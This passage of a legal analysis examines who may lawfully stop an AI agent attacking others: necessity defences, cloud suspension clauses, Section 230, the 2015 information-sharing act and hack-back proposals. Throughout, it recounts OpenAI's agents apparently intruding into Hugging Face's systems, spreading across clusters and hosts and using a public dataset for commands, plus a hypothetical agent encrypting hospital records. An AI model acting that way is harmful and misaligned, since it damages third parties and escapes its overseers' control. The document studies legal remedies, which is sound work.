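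More than two decades ago, the technology lawyer Curtis Karnow applied the right to abate a nuisance to hijacked "zombie" servers. He argued that a victim could enter without permission to stop the nuisance, and could even sue the wrongdoer for the cost (OODA Loop, 2003). He thought the theory had promise if a court could be persuaded to consider it. Even for physical property, the person abating the nuisance usually has to ask the owner to deal with it first, unless there is no time, and must not do more damage than necessary.

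Dangerous animals are a closer comparison to AI agents, since they can move about and do harm without their owner directing them. In *Putnam v. Payne*, an 1816 New York case that Cohan describes, a man shot a dog that was running loose in a village. The dog had often attacked passers-by, and its owner had ignored requests to kill or confine it. A mad dog had bitten it a few days earlier. A village ordinance allowed anyone to kill a loose dog. The court held that the common law also justified the shooting, even though the dog was not attacking anyone at the time.

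Farmers have long had a similar privilege to kill a dog that attacks their livestock. In England, section 9 of the Animals Act 1971 makes this a statutory defence. The dog must be worrying the animals or about to do so, and there must be no other reasonable way to stop it. The defence can also cover a dog that is still nearby after an attack, if nobody has it under control and there is no practicable way to find out who owns it. Reasonable belief in these facts is enough, but whoever kills or injures the dog must report it to the police within 48 hours.

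Much of this would suit an AI agent whose operator nobody can identify. But the Act protects only those responsible for the livestock or the land it is on, so a similar rule for AI would cover the hospital but not a volunteer researcher. A farmer can also see what the shot will hit, whereas someone shutting down a server may not know who else depends on it.

### Applying the rules to an AI agent

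In the earlier hospital example, an agent has begun to encrypt patient records, and a volunteer researcher is deciding whether to log in and stop it. The danger to the hospital is clearly imminent. The danger would be less clearly imminent if the agent were only looking for a way in, as OpenAI's agents seemed to be when OpenAI's monitoring flagged them in June 2026. An outsider who stopped them then might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but would have struggled to prove that a disaster was imminent.

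The researcher must also reasonably believe that stopping the agent is necessary. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity*, a teaching summary, lists this requirement for both public and private necessity. An action can meet it even if it later proves unnecessary, as in the English case *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), which Cohan recounts. A gamekeeper protecting his employer's hunting rights burned a strip of heath to keep a fire from spreading. About fifty men soon put out the main fire without needing the strip, and his own fire damaged more land. The court found for the gamekeeper's side because the danger was real and his response was reasonable when he made it.

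*Cope* gives less help to someone who is wrong about the danger itself. An agent that appears to be attacking a hospital might be running a security test that the hospital ordered. A researcher who could have telephoned the hospital but didn't would struggle to argue that the mistake was reasonable. Older American authority was stricter. In *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847), a New Jersey court said that a citizen who destroyed a building to stop a fire risked liability for misjudging whether doing so was necessary.

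The response must also be proportionate. In *Strike and Counterstrike* (2003), Karnow argued that disabling an attacker's machine is proportionate to the threat of corrupted files, although destroying the attacker's data might not be. In *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State* (1992), a New York appeals court reviewed the state's destruction of a car that a fire in a state office building had contaminated with toxic chemicals. The state had tried to clean the car first. Ordinarily, the court said, the state would only have had to show that the car was dangerous and that intervention was necessary. But because the state had started cleaning the car in order to return it, it had to prove that it had made a reasonable effort. The state lost, as the only cleaning method it could identify was a single use of a household cleaner.

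An intervener who pauses an agent and later deletes it could have to provide the same proof. Under a literal reading of the decision, someone who tries a milder measure first faces a stricter test than someone who destroys the property at once. Pausing is still the safer first step.

A court would also ask whether an official could have dealt with the danger. Under the Restatement, a private person may act under public necessity if no competent official is available, or if one is available but unreasonably refuses to act. Once the authorities have taken control, private action is ordinarily unreasonable.

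*Protectus Alpha Navigation Co. v. North Pacific Grain Growers* (1985) shows that a private party who overrides officials in an emergency can be held liable. Firefighters were within minutes of putting out a fire aboard a ship when the dock's foreman arrived. Within five minutes he had the ship cast off, against the shouted orders of two senior fire officers. It drifted away from the firefighting equipment with firefighters still aboard. One man died and the ship was destroyed. The trial court rejected defenses of both public and private necessity, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an award of nearly $9.6 million against the foreman's employer, including $500,000 in punitive damages.

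The fire chief's counterpart in an AI emergency is less obvious. The hospital can call the FBI, but Karnow observed that a call to the police starts an investigation that can last months and does not stop an attack in the short term. A court might accept that no official able to stop the agent was available, but it would then ask why nobody had called the cloud host. If the host answers its emergency line, the researcher has little claim to necessity.

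### Necessity as a defence to federal charges

Even if necessity defeats the operator's trespass claim, the party who intervened may still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Huang (2014), in *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege for Victims of Cyber Attacks*, concludes that the Act probably contains no privilege for defending one's property, and that it still applies when state tort law excuses a counterattack. Huang therefore proposed that Congress add a limited privilege to the Act.

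It is uncertain whether a federal defendant can rely on necessity if the statute does not mention it. The Supreme Court called this "an open question" in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). The cooperative supplied marijuana to patients under a California law and argued that medical necessity excused its breach of the federal drug statute. The Court rejected the defence. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that necessity cannot succeed where the legislature has already weighed the competing values, and that Congress had determined that marijuana had no accepted medical use. Three justices agreed with the result but objected to the majority's broader remarks about necessity.

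A prosecutor could argue that Congress has also weighed the values at stake in computer intrusions. The drug statute allowed marijuana only for government-approved research, and the computer-crime statute expressly exempts only law-enforcement and intelligence work. On this view, Congress considered who should be allowed to break into computers and left private parties out. An intervener would reply that the drug statute rested on a specific finding that marijuana had no accepted medical use, while the computer-crime statute contains no comparable finding that stopping an attack has no value. The reply is fair, but relying on it to enter someone's server would be risky.

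The intervener would also have to show that they had no reasonable legal alternative, a condition the Supreme Court applied to escaped prisoners in *United States v. Bailey* (1980). The researcher's failure to call the host could therefore defeat the defence in a criminal case too. State charges may be easier to defend against, since many states, including New York and Texas, have written some form of necessity into their criminal law.

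### Whether the existing defences are enough

There is a good case for leaving the common law as it is. It already protects people who make reasonable decisions under pressure, and it held the foreman in *Protectus Alpha* responsible for an unreasonable one. The payment rule in *Vincent* also gives victims a reason to act only when they stand to save more than the damage they would cause. A company that saves records worth $1 million by causing a $20,000 outage still comes out well ahead after paying for the outage.

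This incentive is weaker for hosts and researchers, who may prevent large losses to other people and gain nothing themselves. Public necessity would spare them from paying damages, but only if a court later decided that enough people had been in danger.

That decision can take years. Geary lost at trial and was not cleared until 1853, more than three years after the fire. *Cope* took three trials and almost three years. Ploof waited nearly four years just to learn that his case could go ahead. Computer attacks, by contrast, can be over in minutes. Karnow cites the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program that infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes in 2003.

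Even so, Geary, the gamekeeper and Ploof all acted without waiting for legal certainty. Uncertainty may have deterred others, but people who hold back rarely appear in the law reports. Huang argues that legal ambiguity deters legitimate security professionals from using the full range of defences. Some of that deterrence is useful, since it also discourages people from breaking into the wrong machine.

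Lawmakers dealt with a similar problem in city fires. The statute in *American Print Works* let certain officers decide whether a building had to be destroyed to stop a fire, and it made their judgment conclusive, so an owner could not later challenge it before a jury. But the statute left ordinary citizens under the common law. A shopkeeper who blew up a house to stop a fire would still have had to persuade a court that it was necessary. The court in *Surocco* also urged California's legislature to regulate such demolitions and decide how to compensate the owners.

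## Cloud providers acting inside their own infrastructure

A cloud host rarely needs the defence of necessity to stop a customer's AI agent, because its contract usually lets it suspend an account that endangers other people. This makes the host the obvious party for a victim to call. But the contract binds only the host and its customer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect the host further, though Congress wrote neither with AI agents in mind and both leave gaps.

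### Suspension clauses

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to "any third party", according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Because the clause covers third parties, AWS can act to protect a hospital under attack even if the hospital isn't a customer. AWS may also suspend a customer over possible harm to its own systems, legal liability or fraud, or over a material breach of the agreement. It can limit the suspension to a single end user or one part of the service.

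An earlier version, also on ConductAtlas, favored AWS more. It applied "if we determine" that a risk existed, and any breach was enough, material or not. Under the newer wording, a customer can argue that the evidence would not have convinced a sensible provider.

OpenAI, which sells access to its models, keeps more discretion. Its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it suspend a customer if it decides "in our sole discretion" that this is necessary to prevent harm to the customer, to others or to OpenAI. It promises only to try to give advance notice. American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, so a customer could still sue if OpenAI invented the danger, but would have a much weaker case for claiming that OpenAI misjudged it.

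Many cloud customers have end users of their own. Under the AWS customer agreement, a customer that learns one of its end users has caused a violation must suspend that user's access immediately. This puts the first duty to act on the company closest to the user, which can often stop one agent without disrupting anyone else.

Under the reseller terms in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS notifies the reseller of a suspension, and only the reseller is responsible for telling the customer. The security ground for suspension is also narrower, covering risks to AWS and its other customers but not to outsiders. To suspend service to protect a hospital that uses a different cloud, AWS would need another ground, such as a breach of its policies.

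### From abuse report to suspension

Suppose the hospital traces the attack to a cloud server. Its report to the host should give the server's internet address, the exact time of the attack and some logs. The time matters because hosts reassign addresses, and an hour later the address may belong to another customer. The host then matches the address to an account and checks its own records for signs of the attack, such as a burst of connections to the hospital.

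The host then decides how much to switch off. Blocking the server's outgoing traffic may end the attack while leaving the agent's files and memory intact. Pausing the whole server also stops whatever else the customer runs on it. Copying the disk and memory first preserves evidence for any later dispute and perhaps the key to the encrypted patient records.

Under the AWS clause, AWS can notify the customer and suspend the account immediately. If the customer has not fixed the problem after 30 days, AWS may be able to end the agreement. Terms that cover unlawful content can be slower. AWS China, for example, notifies the customer and may remove the material or suspend the service if the material is still there two business days later. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face worker to several clusters, so a host facing a similar attack would want to use a security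 clause instead.

Even a cloud provider that can suspend access immediately can't act until someone notices the attack. OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days before the company asked Modal to shut them out.

### What a wrongly suspended customer can claim

To win a contract claim, a customer whose harmless application went offline would have to show that the contract's suspension clause did not allow the host to suspend the application, and that the suspension caused a loss.

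Even a customer who wins may recover little. Cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. An online shop that paid its host $24,000 in a year and lost $500,000 in sales might recover at most $24,000, and possibly nothing for the lost sales. Courts may refuse to apply these limits to gross negligence, which is why that claim matters so much in Delta's suit against CrowdStrike. Some European countries also restrict how far a company can exclude liability for deliberate or grossly careless harm. According to its *Recent Changes*, AWS changed its liability section in September 2025 to refer to limits imposed by applicable law, and made further changes for EU customers of its European subsidiary.

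The liability cap does not bind people who never signed the contract. If the suspended server also ran a home-monitoring service, a patient hurt by the outage could sue the host for negligence and claim the full cost of the injury. The host could argue that it acted reasonably on the information it had, or that it owed the patient no duty of care, but it would have to do so in court. A contract therefore protects a host against most claims for business losses but does little against claims for physical injury.

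### Section 230 and the blocking of harmful software

Section 230 is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but section 230(c)(2) also protects companies that block material. Paragraph (A) bars civil liability for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material the provider considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (B) bars it for giving others the technical means to restrict access to such material. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, explains in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* (2019) that a host removing material from its own service relies on (A), while a security firm sending blocking instructions to its users relies on (B).

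In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied paragraph (B) to security software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified the program as adware and blocked parts of it. Zango sued for interference with its contracts, among other claims, alleging that users who chose to allow the program still faced constant warnings or could not install it.

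Kaspersky won without a trial. Zango argued that Congress meant to protect websites and internet providers, not the makers of filters. The court held that Kaspersky qualified as a provider of an "interactive computer service" because its customers connected to its update servers. Zango had not properly argued that its program was unobjectionable, so the court did not decide how freely a security firm can call something objectionable.

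That question came up in the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes both sold security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that, in its view, users did not seem to like. Its software then began quarantining Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma alleged that the new definition was a pretext for taking its customers.

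The trial judge dismissed the case, reading *Zango* to let security firms block whatever they found objectionable. The appeals court reversed 2–1. It held that section 230(c)(2) gives no immunity for blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus", and that Enigma had alleged enough for its suit to continue. The dissenting judge thought the majority had added a limit that Congress did not write.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The trial judge dismissed it again, and the Ninth Circuit reversed again, holding that the labels Malwarebytes put on Enigma's products might count as false advertising. In the latest reported ruling, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (N.D. Cal. 6 June 2024), the same judge refused to dismiss the case and gave Malwarebytes two weeks to answer the complaint. More than seven years after Enigma sued, the case was still at an early stage, and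 no court had decided whether Malwarebytes acted to hurt a rival.

Goldman, who represented a group of law professors supporting Malwarebytes, predicts in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that most security firms will never again label another security firm's product a threat, even when the label is accurate. But the exception may be narrower than it sounds. LexBlog reports that in a later case, *Asurvio v. Malwarebytes*, a California federal court upheld the immunity despite a claim of anticompetitive conduct. The court did not regard Asurvio, which sold computer tune-up software, as a direct competitor of Malwarebytes.

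A host that stops an AI agent could try to use paragraph (A). *Zango* quotes an earlier Ninth Circuit footnote saying that section 230(c)(2) protects providers against contract claims over removing a customer's posting. Hugging Face's closure of the public dataset that the agents were using to send commands would fit that description fairly well, because a dataset is material that a user has posted. Modal would have a harder case, because its customer's application was a running program, and a court might not accept that shutting down a server counts as restricting access to "material".

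Good faith could also be hard to establish early in a case. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models and host businesses that compete with them. A suspended customer could cite *Enigma* and allege that the security concern was an excuse. The host might eventually disprove this with its logs, but by then it would have gone through much of the litigation that immunity is meant to prevent. Section 230(c)(2) also covers only civil liability, not criminal charges.

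### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015) is closer to the problem. One of its sections, codified in the U.S. Code as *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a private company monitor its own systems, share information about threats and operate "defensive measures", regardless of other laws.

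Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a defensive measure is almost anything applied to a computer system, or to information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. A firewall rule that rejects an AI agent's traffic would qualify. A threat is an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system's security or availability. The definition does not require a human attacker, so an agent breaking into a hospital's network should count even if its operator never intended the attack.

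A measure does not count as defensive if it "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system belonging to someone who has not consented. This exclusion rules out sending a destructive command to an attacker's server. It is debatable whether it also protects a customer's files on a host's own machine, because the host owns the server but not the customer's programs and data. Blocking the agent's outgoing connections should be legally safer than deleting it. A host could also argue that the customer consented through the suspension clause, if the clause covers what the host did.

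The Act authorises more activities than it protects from lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss promptly any suit against a private company for monitoring or sharing that follows the Act's rules. It does not mention operating a defensive measure, which the Act also authorises.

| What the company does | Does the Act authorise it? | Does the Act bar a suit over it? |
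|---|---|---|
| Monitors its own systems for threats | Yes | Yes |
| Shares threat information with another company or the government | Yes | Yes, if it follows the Act's procedures |
| Operates a defensive measure on its own systems to protect its own rights or property | Yes | No |
| Substantially harms someone else's system without consent | No | No |

A hospital that warns a host would therefore have strong protection, provided it first removes personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The host would have less protection for acting on the warning. If the customer sued, the host could argue in its defence that the Act authorised its defensive measure, but it could not demand the prompt dismissal that the hospital would get.

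The Act would be even less help against a contract claim. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves existing contracts and terms of service in force, so a host that promised not to interrupt a service cannot use the Act to escape that promise. The Act does, however, override state laws that restrict the activities it authorises.

The Act authorises a company to defend its own system "to protect the rights or property of the private entity", meaning the company itself. This leaves another gap, which matters more for AI agents than for ordinary attacks on a host, because an agent that uses a rented server to attack a hospital may do no harm to the host. The host could argue that it was protecting its network's reputation or avoiding liability, and a court might accept that. The hospital can consent in writing to measures on its own network but not on the host's. If an agent does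 harm without attacking a computer, for example by defrauding pensioners over the telephone, the Act is unlikely to apply.

### Lapses and renewals

The Act's protections have also been unreliable lately. They expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of their original ten-year term. The law that ended the subsequent federal government shutdown revived them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.

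That date passed before President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry. A company that shared a warning during the shutdown therefore gained protection months later, too late to help its lawyers decide at the time. Actions taken before a lapse keep their protection regardless.

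Another stopgap, passed in September, extended the Act to 11 December 2026, the current expiry date. In November, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

A long renewal has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) identifies the obstacle as Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. Paul wants the bill to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for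 instance to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Where a host's power runs out

An agent can use several hosts at once, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and each host can shut down only what runs on its own infrastructure. An agent that has copied its program and keys to a second cloud may keep running there after the first suspends it, and the first host has no contract that covers the second cloud.

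The 2015 Act protects hosts from antitrust claims when they exchange threat information or help one another stop an attack. It does not permit boycotts. For example, hosts may tell one another which account an agent is using and how to recognise the agent, but an agreement never to serve the agent's operator again would be much riskier.

A different problem arises when a dangerous AI system shares a cloud account with an innocent user's service. Suppose a software company runs a hospital's appointment system and an unrelated AI agent in the same account. If the agent starts attacking others, the AWS clause allows a partial suspension, but the host has to know which servers belong to which service. The software company has that information but may not respond when the host contacts it. If a reseller stands between them, the hospital may learn of the suspension only when its appointment system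 stops working. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models. It could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

A cloud provider often cannot tell what a customer's program is doing, because encryption may hide the program's data and the provider may have promised not to look. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company monitor information on its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, but it does not override such a promise. An agent carrying out an authorised security test can also look the same as one breaking in. The provider could ask the apparent victim whether it ordered a test. This takes one call if the victim is a hospital with a staffed security desk, but much longer if the agent is probing ten thousand home routers.

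Finally, the host may not want to act. A customer that spends $50 million a year on computing is worth more to the host than the goodwill of a stranger who reports abuse. Under the suspension clauses, the host "may" suspend a customer but does not have to. The 2015 Act creates no duty to act on a warning and no liability for declining to take part. A shield would reduce a reluctant host's legal risk from suspending a customer, but it would not penalize inaction. Perez proposes giving public authorities an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, which would take the decision away from the host.

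### Whether hosts hesitate

The argument against a new shield is that hosts don't need one, because they already own the equipment, write the contracts and cap their own liability. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) note in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that many companies lawfully monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic on them. Microsoft and Google have gone further, disrupting online crime through lawsuits, technical countermeasures and work with public agencies (Bloomberg Government, *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, 2026).

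The opposing argument is that a company's lawyers will hesitate whenever protection is uncertain. The lapse in the 2015 Act is a rough test of this, because its protections disappeared for six weeks before returning. Denis Calderone, the chief technology officer of the security firm Suzu Labs, said that some organisations stopped sharing threat information entirely until the protections returned, but he did not name them (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Daniel saw little change, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Computer Weekly also judged that the effect on sharing had been limited.

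The lapse seems to have stopped a few companies from sharing information, but most of the established exchanges kept running. This is weak evidence about suspensions, because a company that shares less information loses nothing immediately, whereas a host that leaves a dangerous agent running may face angry customers and a lawsuit from the victim. The host also has a contract to rely on, which a company sharing a warning with a stranger usually does not.

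In Perez's study of AI incidents, two language models classified what was missing in cases where someone could have stopped the system and nobody did. For agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. The study did not measure fear of being sued, so it cannot rule out that this fear makes hosts hesitate. But it suggests that a liability shield alone would leave many agents running. OpenAI's conduct also suggests this, since it needed nobody's permission to stop its agents and still let them run after the warning in June.

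The case for a general shield for hosts is therefore weak, but a narrower one is easier to justify. A host that pauses a server to protect a stranger has no clear authorisation under the 2015 Act and no assurance that a lawsuit against it would be dismissed early, and its contracts do not cap its liability to a patient who is hurt. A careful host has most reason to worry about these gaps when the suspended account might be running something that keeps people alive.

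## Victims who strike back and firms hired to do it

If a host refuses to suspend an attacker's account or doesn't answer, the victim can keep defending its own network, which the law mostly allows. It could also hack back at the source of the attack, but in the United States that is usually a crime. Members of Congress have proposed letting victims hack back and letting the president license private firms to do it, but neither proposal has passed. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a third arrangement, under which vetted companies attack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

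### Whose permission counts

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, debated the legality of hack-back with Orin Kerr on a law-firm blog in 2012. Baker pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not define "authorization" and suggested that a victim might have a right to follow stolen data onto the thief's computer. Kerr replied that the Act protects computers, so permission must come from whoever controls the machine.

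Kerr's reading fits the statute better. Baker's reading would let a record company enter any home computer that held a pirated song. It would also do little against an AI agent that encrypts a hospital's records and leaves them where they are, because the hospital would have no stolen data to follow.

In *Mitigative Counterstriking*, published the same year, the law professors Jay Kesan and Carol Hayes divided the response to an intrusion into detecting it, tracing it and striking back. They argued that the law should allow counterstrikes that limit the damage from an attack still under way, but not those meant to punish the attacker. They also wanted innocent third parties to be able to claim compensation, much as the dock owner did in *Vincent*. On this approach, a hospital could justify pausing an agent that was encrypting its files, but not wiping the operator's servers a week later.

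A 2016 report from George Washington University, *Into the Gray Zone*, ranked measures by how far they reach into other people's systems. Sharing information and setting decoys were near the bottom. Tracking beacons and the takedown of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were higher. The report put missions to recover stolen data at the top, along with "white-hat ransomware", which locks stolen files on an intermediary's computer until the intermediary returns them. It treated attacks meant to disrupt or destroy someone else's network as unacceptable, and recommended that companies use the riskiest measures only in close cooperation with the government. Nuala O'Connor, one of its four co-chairs, objected to legalising measures that enter other people's computers.

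Lawyers still grade the options in much the same way. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) rates disabling an attacker's infrastructure as high risk and defending one's own network as low risk. It gives a mixed rating to AI agents that carry out a company's defence. An agent told to probe the company's network might follow an intruder through a compromised server and act on a third party's machines. The company would be responsible even if nobody there had told the agent to leave the network.

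### Deterrence, attribution and retaliation

Supporters of hack-back argue that the police cannot deal with the volume of computer crime. The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*, a 2019 U.S. House bill to legalise some hack-back, noted that the Justice Department prosecuted only 165 computer-fraud cases in 2017. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an August 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. It adds that some large companies have intelligence capabilities close to a government's. If those companies could disable attackers' servers, criminals would risk losing the use of them each time they attacked.

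Deterrence is a weaker argument for letting victims strike back when the attacker is a runaway AI agent, because the agent's operator may not know about the attack and so may have no decision to reconsider. The better argument is that disabling the agent would still stop the attack.

The two sides also disagree about how reliably a victim can identify an attacker. Baker argued that attackers make security mistakes too, and leave traces that a skilled investigator can follow. But investigators need time, and Hugging Face's first trace in July led only to Modal's customer. Kerr had warned years earlier that a right to strike back would encourage someone who wants to damage a company to route an attack through its computers, so that the victim strikes back at the company.

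Striking back may harm others even when the attacker has been correctly identified. Raghavan and colleagues note that an operation against one virtual machine in a cloud can affect the physical equipment it runs on, which other customers share.

Attackers may also retaliate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted a botnet run by Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking group, the hackers flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A private company cannot count on attackers backing off when they learn who it is. According to CSIS, companies have told policymakers that they also fear for their staff, particularly if the targets include drug cartels.

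Hack-back is hardest to oppose when the victim destroys nothing. Raghavan and colleagues describe an email company that has mapped a criminal group's servers and found a flaw in its ransomware tools. By exploiting the flaw, the company could send decryption keys to the group's victims, but its employees could go to prison for doing so. An opponent would say that the company should report the flaw to the FBI, which is good advice if the FBI acts before the criminals fix it.

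### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill

Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the bill in 2017, and Graves reintroduced it unchanged in June 2019. It would have amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in two main ways.

The first change would have exempted certain tracking beacons from the Act entirely, so neither prosecutors nor the attacker could have used it against a company that planted one. A beacon is code that a company puts in its own files to report where it is after a thief copies them. To qualify, the code could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or intentionally open a back door into it.

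The second change allowed victims to enter an attacker's computer, but gave them only a defence to criminal charges. To use it, a person or company had to be the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion". The victim could act directly or direct someone else to act, so the defence would have covered a hired security firm but not a volunteer acting without the victim's direction.

The permitted act was narrower than the phrase "hack back" suggests. A defender could enter the attacker's computer to gather information for one of three purposes: identifying the attacker for the authorities, disrupting continued activity against the defender's network, or studying the attacker's behaviour to improve defences. The wording leaves unclear whether the defender could disrupt the attack from inside the attacker's computer, or could only collect information there and use it to disrupt the attack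 from elsewhere.

The bill then listed conduct that stayed criminal. A defender lost the protection by doing any of the following:

- intentionally destroying or disabling information on someone else's computer, unless the information belonged to the victim
- recklessly causing physical injury or financial loss of the kinds listed in the Act
- creating a threat to public health or safety
- intentionally doing more on an intermediary's computer than the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack
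- intentionally gaining intrusive or remote access to an intermediary's computer
- intentionally causing a lasting disruption to someone's internet connection that led to listed damage
- affecting government computers used for national security, defence or justice, or certain other government systems

Before acting, the defender had to notify an FBI-led task force, describing the breach, the target, and the steps the defender would take to preserve evidence and protect intermediaries. The defender then had to wait for the FBI to confirm that it had received the notice, which did not mean that it approved of the plan. A defender could submit the plan early for an opinion under a two-year pilot scheme, but the FBI could decide which requests to answer first according to its resources.

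People whose computers the defender entered could still sue under the Act. The bill also required an annual report to Congress on computer crime, including the number of notices filed, and required the Justice Department to update its manual for prosecutors. The protection from prosecution would have expired after two years.

Hugging Face could have gained little from this bill in July 2026. The launchpad belonged to Modal's customer, so it was an intermediary's computer, and the bill ruled out intrusive access to it. OpenAI's servers would have been a more plausible target, since the bill defined an attacker as the person or entity that was "the source" of the intrusion, regardless of intent. But Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was the source. Even if it had known, deleting the agents would have destroyed OpenAI's information, and pausing them might have counted as making that information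 inoperable.

Congress never voted on the bill. The 2017 version did not advance. The 2019 version had 17 cosponsors, up from nine, but Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019), a post on a security blog, predicted that the House Judiciary Committee probably would not consider it. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the bill went to a subcommittee on 28 June 2019 and advanced no further.

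The bill died in committee for lack of support, perhaps partly because some senior officials disliked the idea. Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that he was wary of putting more gunfighters on the street in the Wild West. The bill also offered companies less than they might have wanted, since a company that followed every rule could still lose a civil suit and its employees could still face charges under the laws of another country.

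According to eWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers File Bill to Enable Businesses to Pursue Cyber Criminals*, Graves's office argued that skilled defenders were already using these techniques even though most were illegal. If so, legalising the techniques would bring their use to the FBI's notice, which supports the bill. But the existing law may also not be deterring as much useful action as the bill's supporters claimed, which weakens the case for it.

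The victim of an ongoing data theft can already cut the connection at its own end, which is enough to stop many thefts. The Cipher Brief complains that in forty years Congress has never decided whether the victim may interrupt the transfer, but that is true only of interrupting it on the thief's computer.

### Letters of marque

A letter of marque was a government licence that let a private shipowner capture enemy ships. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant such letters. The licence made lawful what would otherwise have been piracy, but the shipowner normally had to bring a captured ship before a prize court and could keep nothing until the court ruled the capture lawful.

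Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (H.R. 4988) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 August 2025 to revive letters of marque. The bill would let the president commission private people and companies to use "all means reasonably necessary" to seize people and property outside the United States. The president would first have to determine that the target belonged to, or conspired with, a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime and was responsible for an act of aggression against the United States. Each licence holder would have to post a security bond in an amount the president chose.

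Schweikert announced that the bill would deputise licensed cyber operators to pursue foreign criminals, but its text deals much more with seizing people and property than with computers. Its definition of cybercrime includes ransomware, cryptocurrency theft and "pig butchering", a fraud in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before taking the money. But the bill does not amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or grant immunity from lawsuits. A licence holder would have to argue that the bill's permission to use all necessary means overrides the Act's older ban on entering computers without authorisation. The bill also creates no prize court or other tribunal to hear claims from people whose property a licence holder took by mistake.

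Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, liked the idea of allowing some private hacking but predicted that the bill would not pass in its current form, and Congress has not passed it. Even if enacted, the bill would rarely help against an escaped AI agent, because stopping a program is different from seizing property, and a laboratory accident is hard to describe as an act of aggression by a criminal enterprise.

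### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. According to CyberScoop, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then said he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, and that he wanted them to keep the government informed of the threats they faced. Five months later the president authorised companies to take part in offensive operations, but only on the government's behalf.

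The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme in the National Coordination Center, with one director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. It covers surveillance operations, which secretly enter a system to collect information, and effects operations, which disrupt, degrade or destroy a system or the data on it. Shutting down an AI agent would be an effects operation.

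To take part, a company must pass government vetting of its technical ability, its record in cyber operations, the security of its premises and its staff. Only American companies qualify, and the rules must accommodate small specialist firms as well as large ones.

The company then signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department may require it to keep at least $1 million in a bond or escrow account, which the company forfeits if it breaches the contract. That is a small sum for a large defence contractor, but a firm with twenty employees might find it hard to raise.

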